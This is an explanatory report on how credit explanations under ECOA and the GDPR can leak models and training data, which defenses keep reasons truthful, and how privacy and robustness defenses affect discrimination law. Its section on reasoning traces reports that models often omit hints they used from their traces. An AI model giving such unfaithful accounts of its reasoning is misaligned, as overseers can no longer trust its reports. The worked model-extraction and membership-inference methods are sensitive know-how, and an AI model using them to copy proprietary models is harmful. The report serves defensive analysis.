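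In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had similarly ordered Uber to explain automated decisions about drivers, and did not accept trade secrets as a reason to refuse altogether. A company's best argument is therefore for limiting the detail it discloses. It can explain clearly which factors mattered and how, and ask the authority to keep exact weights and cutoffs confidential.

Under EU law, information counts as a trade secret only if its holder took reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that lets strangers extract its model's weights through a public explanation tool would have trouble showing that it took such steps. Restricting the tool therefore helps the company in court as well as against attackers.

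The GDPR has no general exception for model security. Article 23 lets the EU and its member states restrict the right of access for purposes such as preventing crime, but only through legislation that respects the essence of the right. A bank worried about fraudsters learning its rules needs to rely on such a law or on the trade secret procedure.

ECOA and Regulation B give lenders no comparable procedure for withholding a principal reason, but they protect the model by requiring little detail. Other US law may still forbid a particular disclosure, such as one that would reveal that a bank has filed a confidential suspicious activity report.

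In a 2017 case outside lending, a US federal judge let Houston teachers pursue a claim that their school district had violated due process by rating them with a vendor's secret formula. The judge reasoned that the vendor could keep the formula secret, but that the district might have to stop using the ratings. A vendor could therefore lose a customer by keeping its formula secret, even when the law allows it to.

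### How an explanation gives away a model

The simplest model to copy is a linear one, which multiplies each of d features by a weight and adds a constant:

$$f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_dx_d+b$$

An attacker who can see a linear model's exact scores can recover its weights and intercept with d + 1 queries, where d is the number of features. Setting every feature to zero returns the intercept, b. Setting only the first feature to 1 returns w₁ + b, which reveals the first weight, w₁, and the attacker repeats this for each remaining feature. Logistic regression, common in credit scoring, returns a probability p instead of a score, but the same method works because ln(p/(1 − p)) is a linear function of the features.

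A gradient explanation shows the user how quickly the score changes with each feature. For a linear model, those rates are the weights, so an attacker can read all of them from one explanation and then find the constant by subtracting w·x from the score. With 50 features, this takes one query instead of the 51 needed with scores alone.

A counterfactual can reveal as much without showing any score. Take the earlier rule, 3 × income − 4 × debt ≥ 100, and the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 30. If c is the cutoff, the nearest approved point in straight-line distance is

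$$x' = x+\frac{c-w\cdot x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w = (40,30)+\frac{100-0}{25}\,(3,-4) = (52,14)$$

The suggested change is 12 more in income and 16 less in debt, a ratio of 3 to −4. The weights have the same ratio because the shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle. The point (52, 14) lies on the boundary, so the attacker can calculate the cutoff as 3 × 52 − 4 × 14 = 100. The attacker doesn't learn the lender's original scale, but can predict every decision without it.

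Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that the number of counterfactuals an attacker needs depends on how "nearest" is defined. With straight-line distance, one is enough. If the distance is the sum of the changes, the explainer can usually change a single feature, and the attacker may need d + 1 counterfactuals. Our applicant would then be advised to cut debt from 30 to 5, which reveals one point on the boundary but not the weight on income. This safer explanation can also be more useful, because the advice is easier to follow.

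| What each answer contains | Answers needed to copy a linear model's decisions |
|---|---|
| Exact score | d + 1 |
| Exact score and gradient | 1 |
| Nearest counterfactual, straight-line distance | 1 |
| Nearest counterfactual, sum of changes | Up to d + 1 |
| Names of the main factors | No fixed number, since names alone don't give exact weights |

These results assume that the explainer is exact and that the attacker can enter any values, including impossible ones. Real models are also rarely linear.

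### Experiments on copying and membership inference

In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019), Milli, Schmidt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the units, the number of gradient queries needed to copy a neural network with one hidden layer of h units grows roughly as h × log h. The number of label queries needed grows at least as fast as d × h, where d is the number of inputs. Ignoring constant factors, copying a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units takes about 460 gradient queries or 78,400 label queries. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the copy reached 95 percent accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. For larger image models, using gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold.

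*Model Extraction from Counterfactual Explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) trained copies of a model on queries and the counterfactuals returned for them. On census data used to predict income, a copy agreed with the original about 93 percent of the time after 1,000 queries, though the attacker knew only how each feature was distributed on its own. Offering several different counterfactuals per query made copying easier because they show more of the model's decision boundary, which is also why they help applicants.

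Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021) studied membership inference in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*. Training tends to leave training records farther from the decision boundary, so the model's output changes less around them. A gradient explanation for a training record often contains smaller and more uniform numbers than one for a new record. Their simplest attack measures the variance of those numbers and guesses that the record was in the training data if the variance is below a threshold. The attack worked better on overfitted models, and its success varied with the number of features and classes.

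Later work found that this leak varies widely by setting. *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of 25 attacks, describes one that uses the distance between a record and its counterfactual. In its best reported setting, on home loan data, the attack identified 5.13 percent of training-set members while wrongly flagging 1 percent of non-members. In several other settings it did little better than chance. The EU test for anonymity protects every individual, so even the 5 percent could matter to a company that claims its model is anonymous.

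Another attack in the survey identified 2.2 to 3.7 percent of the members of an image dataset at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, which is 22 to 37 times better than random guessing. The attackers used explanations to choose which parts of an image to alter. But a version without explanations also did much better than older attacks, so the explanations account for only part of the improvement.

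Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, showed that an attacker can use optimal counterfactuals to reconstruct decision trees and random forests exactly. Lenders use such models widely, but the attack requires the service to find the nearest counterfactual inside a region the attacker chooses. Few deployed services offer that.

In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested SHAP and LIME, two popular tools that estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. They ran an existing extraction attack on 30 combinations of datasets and models, and compared using the tools' feature rankings with using random choices. The rankings gave no overall advantage. On average, copies made with SHAP rankings agreed with the original model 0.16 percentage points less often than copies made with random choices, and with LIME the difference was 0.64 points.

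LIME's default version also reports the range in which each value falls, and these ranges did help attackers, by up to 41 points. But the ranges come from the quartiles of the background data, not from the model, so attackers who had similar data could calculate them without requesting explanations. The team then built an attack that used no explanations, and it beat the original explanation-based attack by 7 points on datasets with continuous features.

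This is reassuring for lenders that send lists of reasons, but it doesn't show that rankings are always harmless. The attackers in these tests saw the model's probabilities, and a ranking might help an attacker more if they see only the decision, as a rejected applicant does. The tests also covered only one way of using the rankings. The evidence of danger is much stronger for raw gradients and exact counterfactuals, though no law discussed here requires a company to release raw gradients.

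### A letter and an open interface

A letter that names four factors behind a lender's decision reveals much less about the lender's model than a gradient does. If the model has 20 factors, there are 4,845 ways to choose four of them, so the letter carries at most about 12 bits of information about the model. A gradient with 20 numbers, each stored in 32 bits, can carry 640 bits. The number of bits limits how much an attacker can learn from each answer, though this rough count doesn't directly measure an attack's success.

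A script can send 1,000 queries to an open interface in minutes. To collect 1,000 adverse action notices, an attacker would have to submit 1,000 applications that look real, pass whatever identity checks the lender uses, and wait up to 30 days for each answer. Submitting fake applications may also be fraud.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) warned in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that giving people more explanations, or a tool to explore the effects of different changes, would eventually risk revealing the model. They also saw a drawback in disclosing less, because a company that chooses which few facts to disclose gains power over the applicant and may choose those that serve its own interests.

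Many websites have a tool that lets visitors check whether they qualify for a loan before they apply. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender that evaluates a visitor's information and says it would refuse the loan has denied an application and owes the visitor a notice. If the tool shows reasons instantly and accepts invented details, an attacker can use it as an explanation interface, even though the lender didn't intend to provide one. The lender could require identity checks before giving an individual answer, or show anonymous visitors only general loan terms.

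Even a single explanation needs protection after it leaves the model, because it can reveal the applicant's data. For a linear model with independent features, a SHAP value equals the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If the weight on income is 3, the average income is 50 and the SHAP value is −30, the applicant's income is 50 − 30/3 = 40. Someone who knows the model and intercepts the report can recover figures the report omits. Oksuz and colleagues stress that privacy protections applied during training don't prevent this, since the applicant may not be in the training data. A notice that lists income as a reason without giving its SHAP value avoids the problem.

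### Which defenses survive a duty to give true reasons

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaved on a particular input. US and EU law both require something like this, using the phrases "factors actually considered" and "actually applied" respectively. A company therefore can't explain a secret model's decisions with a simpler public model unless the explanation still describes the real decision, and there is no agreed test for whether it does.

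*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency measures whether the listed factors alone would produce the same result, and comprehensiveness measures whether the result would change without them. Suppose a model assigns a 90 percent chance of default to anyone with a bankruptcy or a recent missed payment, and 10 percent to everyone else. An applicant has both problems, but the notice lists only the bankruptcy. The notice scores perfectly on sufficiency because the bankruptcy alone gives 90 percent, but it scores zero on comprehensiveness because the missed payment would still give 90 percent without the bankruptcy.

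US lenders may not leave out a principal reason for a decision, which suggests that they should care about comprehensiveness. A lender in this position should list both problems. It should also choose its measure before testing a defense, for the same reason that a provider should choose an accuracy metric before seeing the results.

| Defense | Is it compatible with true reasons? |
|---|---|
| Noise during training | Yes, if the reasons come from the finished model |
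| Noise in each decision | Rarely, because the noise can be the real reason |
| Averaging several models | Yes, if the reasons describe the average |
| Picking a model at random for each applicant | Only with a record of which model decided, and it remains hard to justify |
| Noise in the explanation | Only if the main reasons stay the same |
| Coarse reason codes | Yes in the US, if specific and true; possibly too little in the EU |
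| Limits per person | Yes for extra queries, no for required notices |

Some defenses add random noise to every score so that an attacker can't calculate the model's weights exactly. If the lender uses the noisy score to decide, it will refuse some applicants because of the noise. With normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 4 points, an applicant 2 points above the cutoff has a 31 percent chance of refusal. No factor in the application explains that refusal, and few lenders would want to give random noise as the reason. A lender could avoid these refusals by deciding with the exact score and adding noise only to the number it displays, but it can't do this with a credit score, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose any credit score it used.

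Noise added during training causes no such conflict. A model trained with differential privacy has fixed weights once training ends, so the lender can use those weights to explain decisions.

An ensemble that averages the scores of several models can make an individual training record harder to detect. The lender can still explain the result, because the SHAP value for an average of models is the average of their SHAP values. Choosing one model at random for each applicant confuses an attacker more than averaging does, but two identical applicants may then get different decisions. The lender would have to explain the model that made the decision, and the applicant could fairly ask why that model was chosen.

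Adding noise to an explanation can change which reasons it lists. Suppose an applicant's fourth and fifth largest shortfalls are 11 and 10 points, and the lender adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each. The two would change places about 36 percent of the time, so a notice listing the four largest factors would often omit the true fourth. The lender could send the noisy notice only if the main reasons had not changed, but the noise would then hide much less.

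Noise doesn't always stop copying either. Oksuz and colleagues report that one defense against extraction of image models changed the accuracy of the stolen copies by at most 0.65 percentage points. Defenses against membership inference have done better. In a test of 15 explanation methods, clipping, masking and noise reduced the leak by 46.5 to 95 percent, while lowering usefulness by at most 3.3 percent on average. But researchers' usefulness scores don't establish that a notice gives the right reasons for a decision.

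**Differentially private explanations.** If a model is differentially private, an explanation that uses only the model and the applicant's own data reveals no more about the training records than the guarantee allows. Many explainers also consult a separate set of records for comparison, and those records need their own protection. An attacker can still copy the model or recover an applicant's income from a SHAP report.

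In *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, Ezzeddine and colleagues (2025) tested differential privacy in the model, the counterfactual generator, both and neither. Oksuz and colleagues report that private counterfactuals made attackers' copies of a model less accurate, with accuracy closer to that of copies made without counterfactuals, while the counterfactuals kept some of their value to users.

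A lender that sends an applicant a noisy counterfactual risks telling them something false. If the lender says an income of 52 would be enough when the model requires 55, the applicant may get the raise and be refused again. The lender should check each counterfactual on the real model before sending it. But if the model itself isn't differentially private, the check uses unprotected information and weakens the privacy guarantee.

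Coarse reasons, such as "debt" or "length of employment", are the safest choice in the United States, where the commentary expressly allows them. They must still name the real factor, so a lender can't tick the closest entry on a sample form if the model used something else. In the EU, a bare list of such reasons may not help people understand a decision well enough to contest it.

A European lender can make a counterfactual coarser without making it false by rounding each figure in the direction that favors approval. In the earlier example, it could suggest an income of 60 and a debt of 10 instead of 52 and 14. The applicant would still be approved, since 3 × 60 − 4 × 10 = 140, but an attacker would see equal changes of 20 in both features and wrongly conclude that the weights are equal in size. Many rounded answers would still narrow down the boundary. The applicant would also be told to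 change more than necessary, so the lender should say that the figures are sufficient but not the minimum.

A lender can limit how many simulations and other optional explanations each person gets, but it can't refuse a required notice because an applicant has already received three. The GDPR lets a company charge for or refuse excessive requests, especially repeated ones, but the company must show that they are excessive. Limits per person also do little against an attacker with many accounts. When one exact counterfactual is enough to reveal a linear model, even a limit of one is too high, so the lender has to make the explanation less revealing.

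### Withheld reasoning traces

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, known as a reasoning trace, before they answer. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw trace and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Anthropic and Google have also replaced raw traces with summaries in many of their products.

Showing users a model's reasoning traces makes the model easier to copy, because a trace gives a copier far more to imitate than a final answer does. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an open model on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model, and it beat an early version of o1 by up to 27 percent on competition mathematics. Withholding traces isn't a complete defense, because users can ask the model to explain its steps in the answer itself. In February 2026 Anthropic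 said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this on a large scale in a copying campaign.

The explanation duties in ECOA, the GDPR and the AI Act give ordinary users no general right to these traces. A recipe from a chatbot, for example, is not a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. If a bank uses a language model to reject loan applications automatically, the applicant has a right to an explanation, but a raw trace would be a poor one. It can run to thousands of words, and the Court of Justice has said that a detailed description of every step is not concise enough.

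A trace may also be unfaithful. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that added hints about the answer to test questions. When models used a hint, their traces mentioned it only 25 percent of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek's R1. Newer models may do better, but a bank can't assume that a trace, or a summary of one, describes the process "actually applied".

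The GDPR's ordinary right of access could cover part of a trace, but only if someone stored it. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. A remark in a trace that an applicant's income is unreliable seems similar. The company could probably supply that remark without the rest of the trace, and it could use the trade secret procedure if the two were hard to separate.

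ECOA requires the lender to give reasons even when a provider hides its model's reasoning trace. The safer design is to have the language model extract facts from documents, such as income from a payslip, and to make the decision with a scoring model whose factors the lender can inspect. The lender can then take the reasons from the scoring model and check the extracted facts against the documents, without needing the trace.

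## Anti-discrimination duties and defenses that treat groups unequally

A lender can give every applicant true reasons for its decision and still refuse one group far more often than another. Anti-discrimination law may then require the lender to justify the difference, even if nobody intended it. The choice of defense matters because differential privacy and adversarial training can both lower accuracy more for some groups than for others. US federal agencies stopped much of their enforcement of this duty in 2025 and 2026, but the duty remains in several statutes and in state law.

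### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms a protected group disproportionately, whatever the intent. The US Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required a high school diploma and test scores for certain jobs without showing that either predicted job performance.

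Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, set out the three steps that courts generally follow in employment cases:

1. The claimant shows that a neutral practice leads to different outcomes for a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves an important and legitimate business goal.
3. The claimant shows that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same goal without undue hardship to the employer.

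The four-fifths rule is a rough test for the first step. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. If a group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest rate for any group, the agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of disparate impact. The agencies wrote the rule for hiring, but lenders also use it as an informal check.

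Suppose the invented lender adds a defense to its scoring model and its approval rates change as follows. The figures are made up.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the defense | 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| After the defense | 48% | 36% | 0.75 |

The ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's falls below four-fifths. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the defense reduces approvals by 20 in group A and 60 in group B. The overall approval rate drops only from 46 to 42 percent, so a lender that checked only that rate could miss the problem. The lender would have to approve 24 more people from group B to bring the ratio back to 0.8.

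A ratio above 0.8 doesn't rule out a discrimination claim. Approval rates of 50 and 42 percent give a ratio of 0.84, but with 1,000 applicants in each group, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 samples, so a claimant could challenge even the original model. With 50 applicants in each group, 24 approvals against 18 give a ratio of 0.75, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The Uniform Guidelines allow for both situations.

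### Less discriminatory alternatives

The lender can argue that preventing evasion or protecting its training data is a legitimate business goal. A claimant might answer that query limits would protect the model equally well with a smaller gap between groups. If the lender gives accurate scoring as its only goal, the claimant could propose the undefended model as the alternative. The lender should therefore record which attack it fears and how much the defense reduces that attack's success, preferably before any complaint.

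*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that because developers can usually train many models with similar accuracy but different effects on groups, companies should have to search for the less discriminatory ones. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2025) cautions that comparing two models reliably requires data not used to build them, because a model that looks fairer on its training data may not be fairer to new applicants.

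Claimants rarely have the data or computing power to train a rival model, and companies often cite trade secrets to refuse access. Cen and colleagues propose a method that needs less of both. An expert trains as few as seven small models, uses them to estimate the best available trade-offs between error and the gap in approval rates, and extrapolates to a model as large as the disputed one. The expert needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the disputed model's size and the amount of data the company used. If the disputed model is far from the best trade-offs, a fairer model with the same performance should exist.

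The experiments behind this method used synthetic data, so its accuracy on real lending or hiring data is uncertain. The method also does not account for security, so a company could reply that the fairer models would be easier to attack. The claimant would then have to train the small models with the same defense.

### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

The EU counterpart is indirect discrimination. Under the EU's directive on racial equality, an apparently neutral practice is unlawful if it puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Other directives apply similar tests to sex and, in employment, to religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. From November 20, 2026, the revised Consumer Credit Directive extends the ban on discrimination in consumer lending to many more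 grounds.

The EU directives contain no four-fifths rule. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the company must prove that it didn't discriminate. A European lender therefore bears more of the burden of proof than an American one, because it has to show that its defense was necessary.

The Court of Justice applied the test to a security measure in *CHEZ* (2015). To prevent tampering, a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters six to seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, compared with 1.7 metres elsewhere. The Court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but the company couldn't rely on "common knowledge" that people in the district tampered with meters. The company also had to show that no less restrictive measure would work and that the harm to residents wasn't excessive. The Court left the final assessment to the Bulgarian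 court. A company whose model defense treats groups unequally can expect similar questions about its evidence of attacks and the alternatives it tried.

### What US agencies still enforce

Regulation B no longer recognizes disparate impact. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the final rule in effect since July 21, states that the "effects test" does not apply under ECOA. Neutral criteria are still unlawful if they act as proxies for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied them to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis.

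The CFPB reasons that ECOA, unlike the main employment and housing statutes, does not mention the effects of a practice. It also fears that lenders would consider race to avoid liability. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Opponents pointed to congressional reports from the 1970s that support an effects test, and some argued that complex AI makes the test more necessary because the test can reveal discrimination without proof of intent.

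If the invented lender offers unsecured loans, the CFPB won't act merely because a defense lowers group B's approval rate to 36 percent, but it could act if the lender chose the defense in order to refuse group B applicants. Because of the word "advantage", a lender that picks a defense specifically to approve more people from group B might face a claim from group A. It is safer to look for a model that reduces errors for everyone.

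The rule applies unless a court suspends it or strikes it down. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged it in federal court, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such suit. ECOA protects a lender that followed an official rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid, but it doesn't protect the lender from claims under other laws.

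Other federal agencies have also retreated:

- **Bank supervision.** The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred upcoming fair lending exams, as Cooley reports.
- **Consumer protection.** The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August 2026. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the commission argued that claims without discriminatory intent exceed its authority.
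- **Employment.** In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the framework in the Uniform Guidelines conflicts with Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute. The federal personnel office stopped using the guidelines on July 31, NT Lakis reports. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) planned to rescind its own version in November, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Employers should check whether it has done so.

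An agency can't repeal disparate-impact liability that comes from a statute. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it too.

| Area | Does disparate impact remain a legal claim? | Who can still bring it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Yes, under Title VII | Workers, after filing a charge with the EEOC |
| Mortgages and housing | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act | Private plaintiffs |
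| Credit cards, car loans and personal loans | Doubtful under ECOA, but yes under some state laws | State authorities, and private plaintiffs where state law allows |

The same defense can therefore be much riskier in a mortgage model than in a credit card model. In *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), Consumer Finance Monitor expects the rule change to matter most for loans that the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover.

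State law reduces that difference. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million after the state's attorney general alleged, among other things, that its underwriting model had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. In September 2026 fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Mortgage lenders have sued to block New Jersey's own disparate impact rule, arguing that it pushes them toward race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

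### Why differentially private training can hurt small groups

At each step, the usual algorithm for differentially private training takes a batch of B records. For each record i, it computes a gradient, g_i, which shows how changing the model's parameters would change its error on that record. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, then adds up the results, adds noise and updates the parameters θ:

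$$\bar g_i=g_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\bar g_i+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

Here η is the step size and σ sets the amount of noise. The first formula, known as clipping, affects small groups more when the model fits them badly, because their gradients are then longer.

In an invented example, a model with one parameter trains on a batch of 90 records from a large group and 10 from a small one. Each record in the large group has a gradient of 1. The model makes bigger errors on the small group, where each record has a gradient of −12. Without clipping, the total is 90 − 120 = −30, so the update favors the small group. Clipping each gradient to a magnitude of at most 1 shrinks the small group's gradients to −1, which changes the total to 90 − 10 = 80 and reverses the direction of the update.

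Noise also obscures the small group's contribution more than the large group's. Suppose a second parameter matters only to the small group. With C at 1, the small group's ten records can contribute at most 10 to that parameter's update, whereas the large group could contribute up to 90 to a parameter that matters to its members. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 is half the small group's maximum contribution but only one-eighteenth of the large group's.

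The damage from noise also depends on how sensitive a group's error is to small changes in the parameters. Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021) analyze this in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*. In the notation above, the noise in each update raises group a's expected error by about

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\eta\sigma C}{B}\right)^2\mathrm{Tr}(H_a)$$

Tr(H_a) measures how sharply group a's error curves around the model's current parameters. It tends to be larger for groups with many people near the boundary between approval and refusal.

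The best-known early evidence comes from *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019), which found that differential privacy reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces in models trained to classify gender from photographs. The model trained without differential privacy already had an accuracy gap between groups, and private training widened it.

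Later results are more mixed. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) started from models trained on other images and used differential privacy for the final training. Its private medical classifiers showed no larger gaps between demographic groups than non-private ones. Using 193,311 chest X-rays, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) found that private training mostly didn't increase disparities by age or sex, but they saw signs that difficult diagnoses and subgroups lost more accuracy.

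*Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 studies and found that the effect of differential privacy on different groups varied with the type of data and the task. Most studies didn't measure this effect. A lender can't assume that results for medical images apply to loan applications, particularly if it has no large outside dataset for the initial training. It has to compare approval and error rates across groups on its own model at the epsilon it intends to use.

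Some remedies create their own legal problems. *Removing Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy in Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Xu, Du and Wu, 2021) proposes giving each group its own clipping limit. To use this method, a company must know every person's group and treat records differently because of it, which a US court might regard as disparate treatment.

The method in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues, 2023) does not use group labels. It scales all gradients by a common factor instead of shortening only the long ones. In the invented batch, dividing every gradient by 12 gives a total of −2.5, which keeps the right direction. But noise with a standard deviation of 5 would often be larger than this total, so the lender would need larger batches or more data.

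### Adversarial training and input filters

Adversarial training can widen accuracy gaps between classes even when every class has the same number of examples. In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2021), Xu, Liu and colleagues adversarially trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes of equal size. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 93 percent for cars but only 65 percent for cats. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 67 percent for cars and 17 percent for cats. Ordinary training didn't produce a similar disparity on unaltered images.

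A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a lender scores past borrowers on a single scale. Scores are normally distributed within each class, with mean 3 and standard deviation 2 for those who repaid, and mean −3 and standard deviation 1 for those who defaulted. The two classes are equally common. The lender approves everyone above the cutoff that minimizes total errors. Adversarial training instead chooses the cutoff that would minimize total errors if an attacker could move any applicant's score by 1.5 in the wrong direction.

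| | Cutoff | Good borrowers refused | Bad borrowers approved | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.78 | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| Adversarial training | −0.08 | 6.2% | 0.2% | 3.2% |

On honest applications, the average error rate rises by about one percentage point, but the refusal rate for good borrowers doubles. Good borrowers are more spread out, so the robust cutoff moves toward them.

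Good and bad borrowers are classes, not protected groups. A gap between classes becomes a discrimination problem if, for example, more of group B's good borrowers fall just above the old cutoff because they have short credit histories. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2021) compared demographic groups directly. In several image models, photographs of people from some groups lay closer to the decision boundary, so an attacker could make the model misclassify them with smaller changes.

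Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, found that training against larger simulated attacks increased the differences in accuracy between classes. A company can therefore try training against smaller attacks, or it can give more weight to the class with the lowest accuracy. Neither step requires data on race or sex, though the company needs such data to check whether the change helped a protected group.

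Filters can also treat groups unequally, even when the main model is unchanged. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. A chatbot's input classifier could make the same error if it learned from similar data. Similarly, a data filter that removes unusual records may remove many legitimate records from a small group.

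### The privacy cost of fairness

A company can train a model under a fairness constraint, such as equal error rates for two groups. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, Chang and Shokri (2021) tested how such constraints affect membership inference. The constrained models leaked more about the disadvantaged group's training records, and the increase was larger when the original data were more biased.

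Reweighting training data to meet a fairness constraint can increase the privacy risk for the people the constraint is supposed to help. If a dataset contains 900 people from one group and 100 from another, giving the groups equal total weight makes each record in the small group count nine times as much as a record in the large group. The model may then fit the small group's records unusually closely, which membership inference can detect.

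Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a weaker effect in *When Fairness Meets Privacy*. Attacks based only on a model's scores did poorly against fair models that choose between two outcomes, such as approve and refuse. But attackers did better when they could compare the fair model's answers with the original's. A company that replaces a biased model with a fairer one should therefore retire the old version completely, much as it should after removing a person's data.

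Membership test results should also be reported separately for each group, because an average over 900 well-protected records and 100 exposed ones can hide the risk to the 100. Differential privacy sets the same limit on leakage for both groups, but it may lower accuracy for the small group and undo some of the gain in fairness.

### Exact fairness is impossible under differential privacy

*On the Compatibility of Privacy and Fairness* (Cummings, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) proves that no training procedure can at once satisfy differential privacy with δ = 0, guarantee exactly equal approval rates among creditworthy members of two groups on every dataset, and always do better than a model that gives everyone the same answer.

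The proof rests on small changes to the data. Suppose each group in dataset D has ten creditworthy applicants, and a model h approves eight from each. Replace one approved applicant in group A with a creditworthy applicant whom h refuses, and call the new dataset D′. The same model now approves seven of ten in group A and eight of ten in group B, so it is no longer exactly fair. If the private procedure M can produce h from D, then

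$$\Pr[M(D')=h]\ \ge\ e^{-\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D)=h]\ >\ 0$$

The procedure therefore sometimes produces an unfair model from D′. Any dataset can be turned into any other by changing one record at a time, so repeating the argument shows that M may produce only models that are exactly fair on every dataset. Any model that approves some creditworthy people and refuses others is unfair on some dataset, which leaves only models that ignore the applicant's details.

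The result no longer applies if the company accepts a small gap. Cummings and colleagues give an efficient procedure that is private and, with high probability, approximately fair and accurate. The gap can be smaller when the groups are larger. For example, a count of approvals protected with an epsilon of 1 typically carries noise of about 1.4 people. That noise changes the approval rate by about 1.4 percentage points in a group of 100 and 0.014 points in a group of 10,000.

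*Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (Mangold, Perrot and colleagues, 2023) similarly shows that, under its assumptions, the upper limit on the difference in fairness between a private model and its non-private counterpart shrinks roughly as √p/n. Here p is the number of parameters and n is the number of records, so four times as much data cuts the limit to about a quarter if p stays the same.

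None of the discrimination laws described here requires exact equality. The four-fifths rule allows a ratio of 0.8, and EU law allows a disadvantage if it is justified, so the impossibility result doesn't make differential privacy unlawful. A company should avoid promising both exact equality and differential privacy in a contract.

### Testing for bias requires sensitive data

A lender needs some information about race to calculate a ratio of approval rates between racial groups. US mortgage lenders must collect it, but Regulation B generally forbids asking about race or sex for other consumer loans. One exception is a self-test, in which a lender checks its own compliance.

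Many lenders instead estimate race from surnames and addresses, and random errors in these estimates can hide a disparity. Suppose the two groups in the invented example are equal in size and the lender assigns 20 percent of each to the wrong group. After the defense, the apparent approval rates are 0.8 × 48 + 0.2 × 36 = 45.6 percent for group A and 0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 48 = 38.4 percent for group B. The true ratio of 0.75 looks like 0.84, so the lender would think it had passed.

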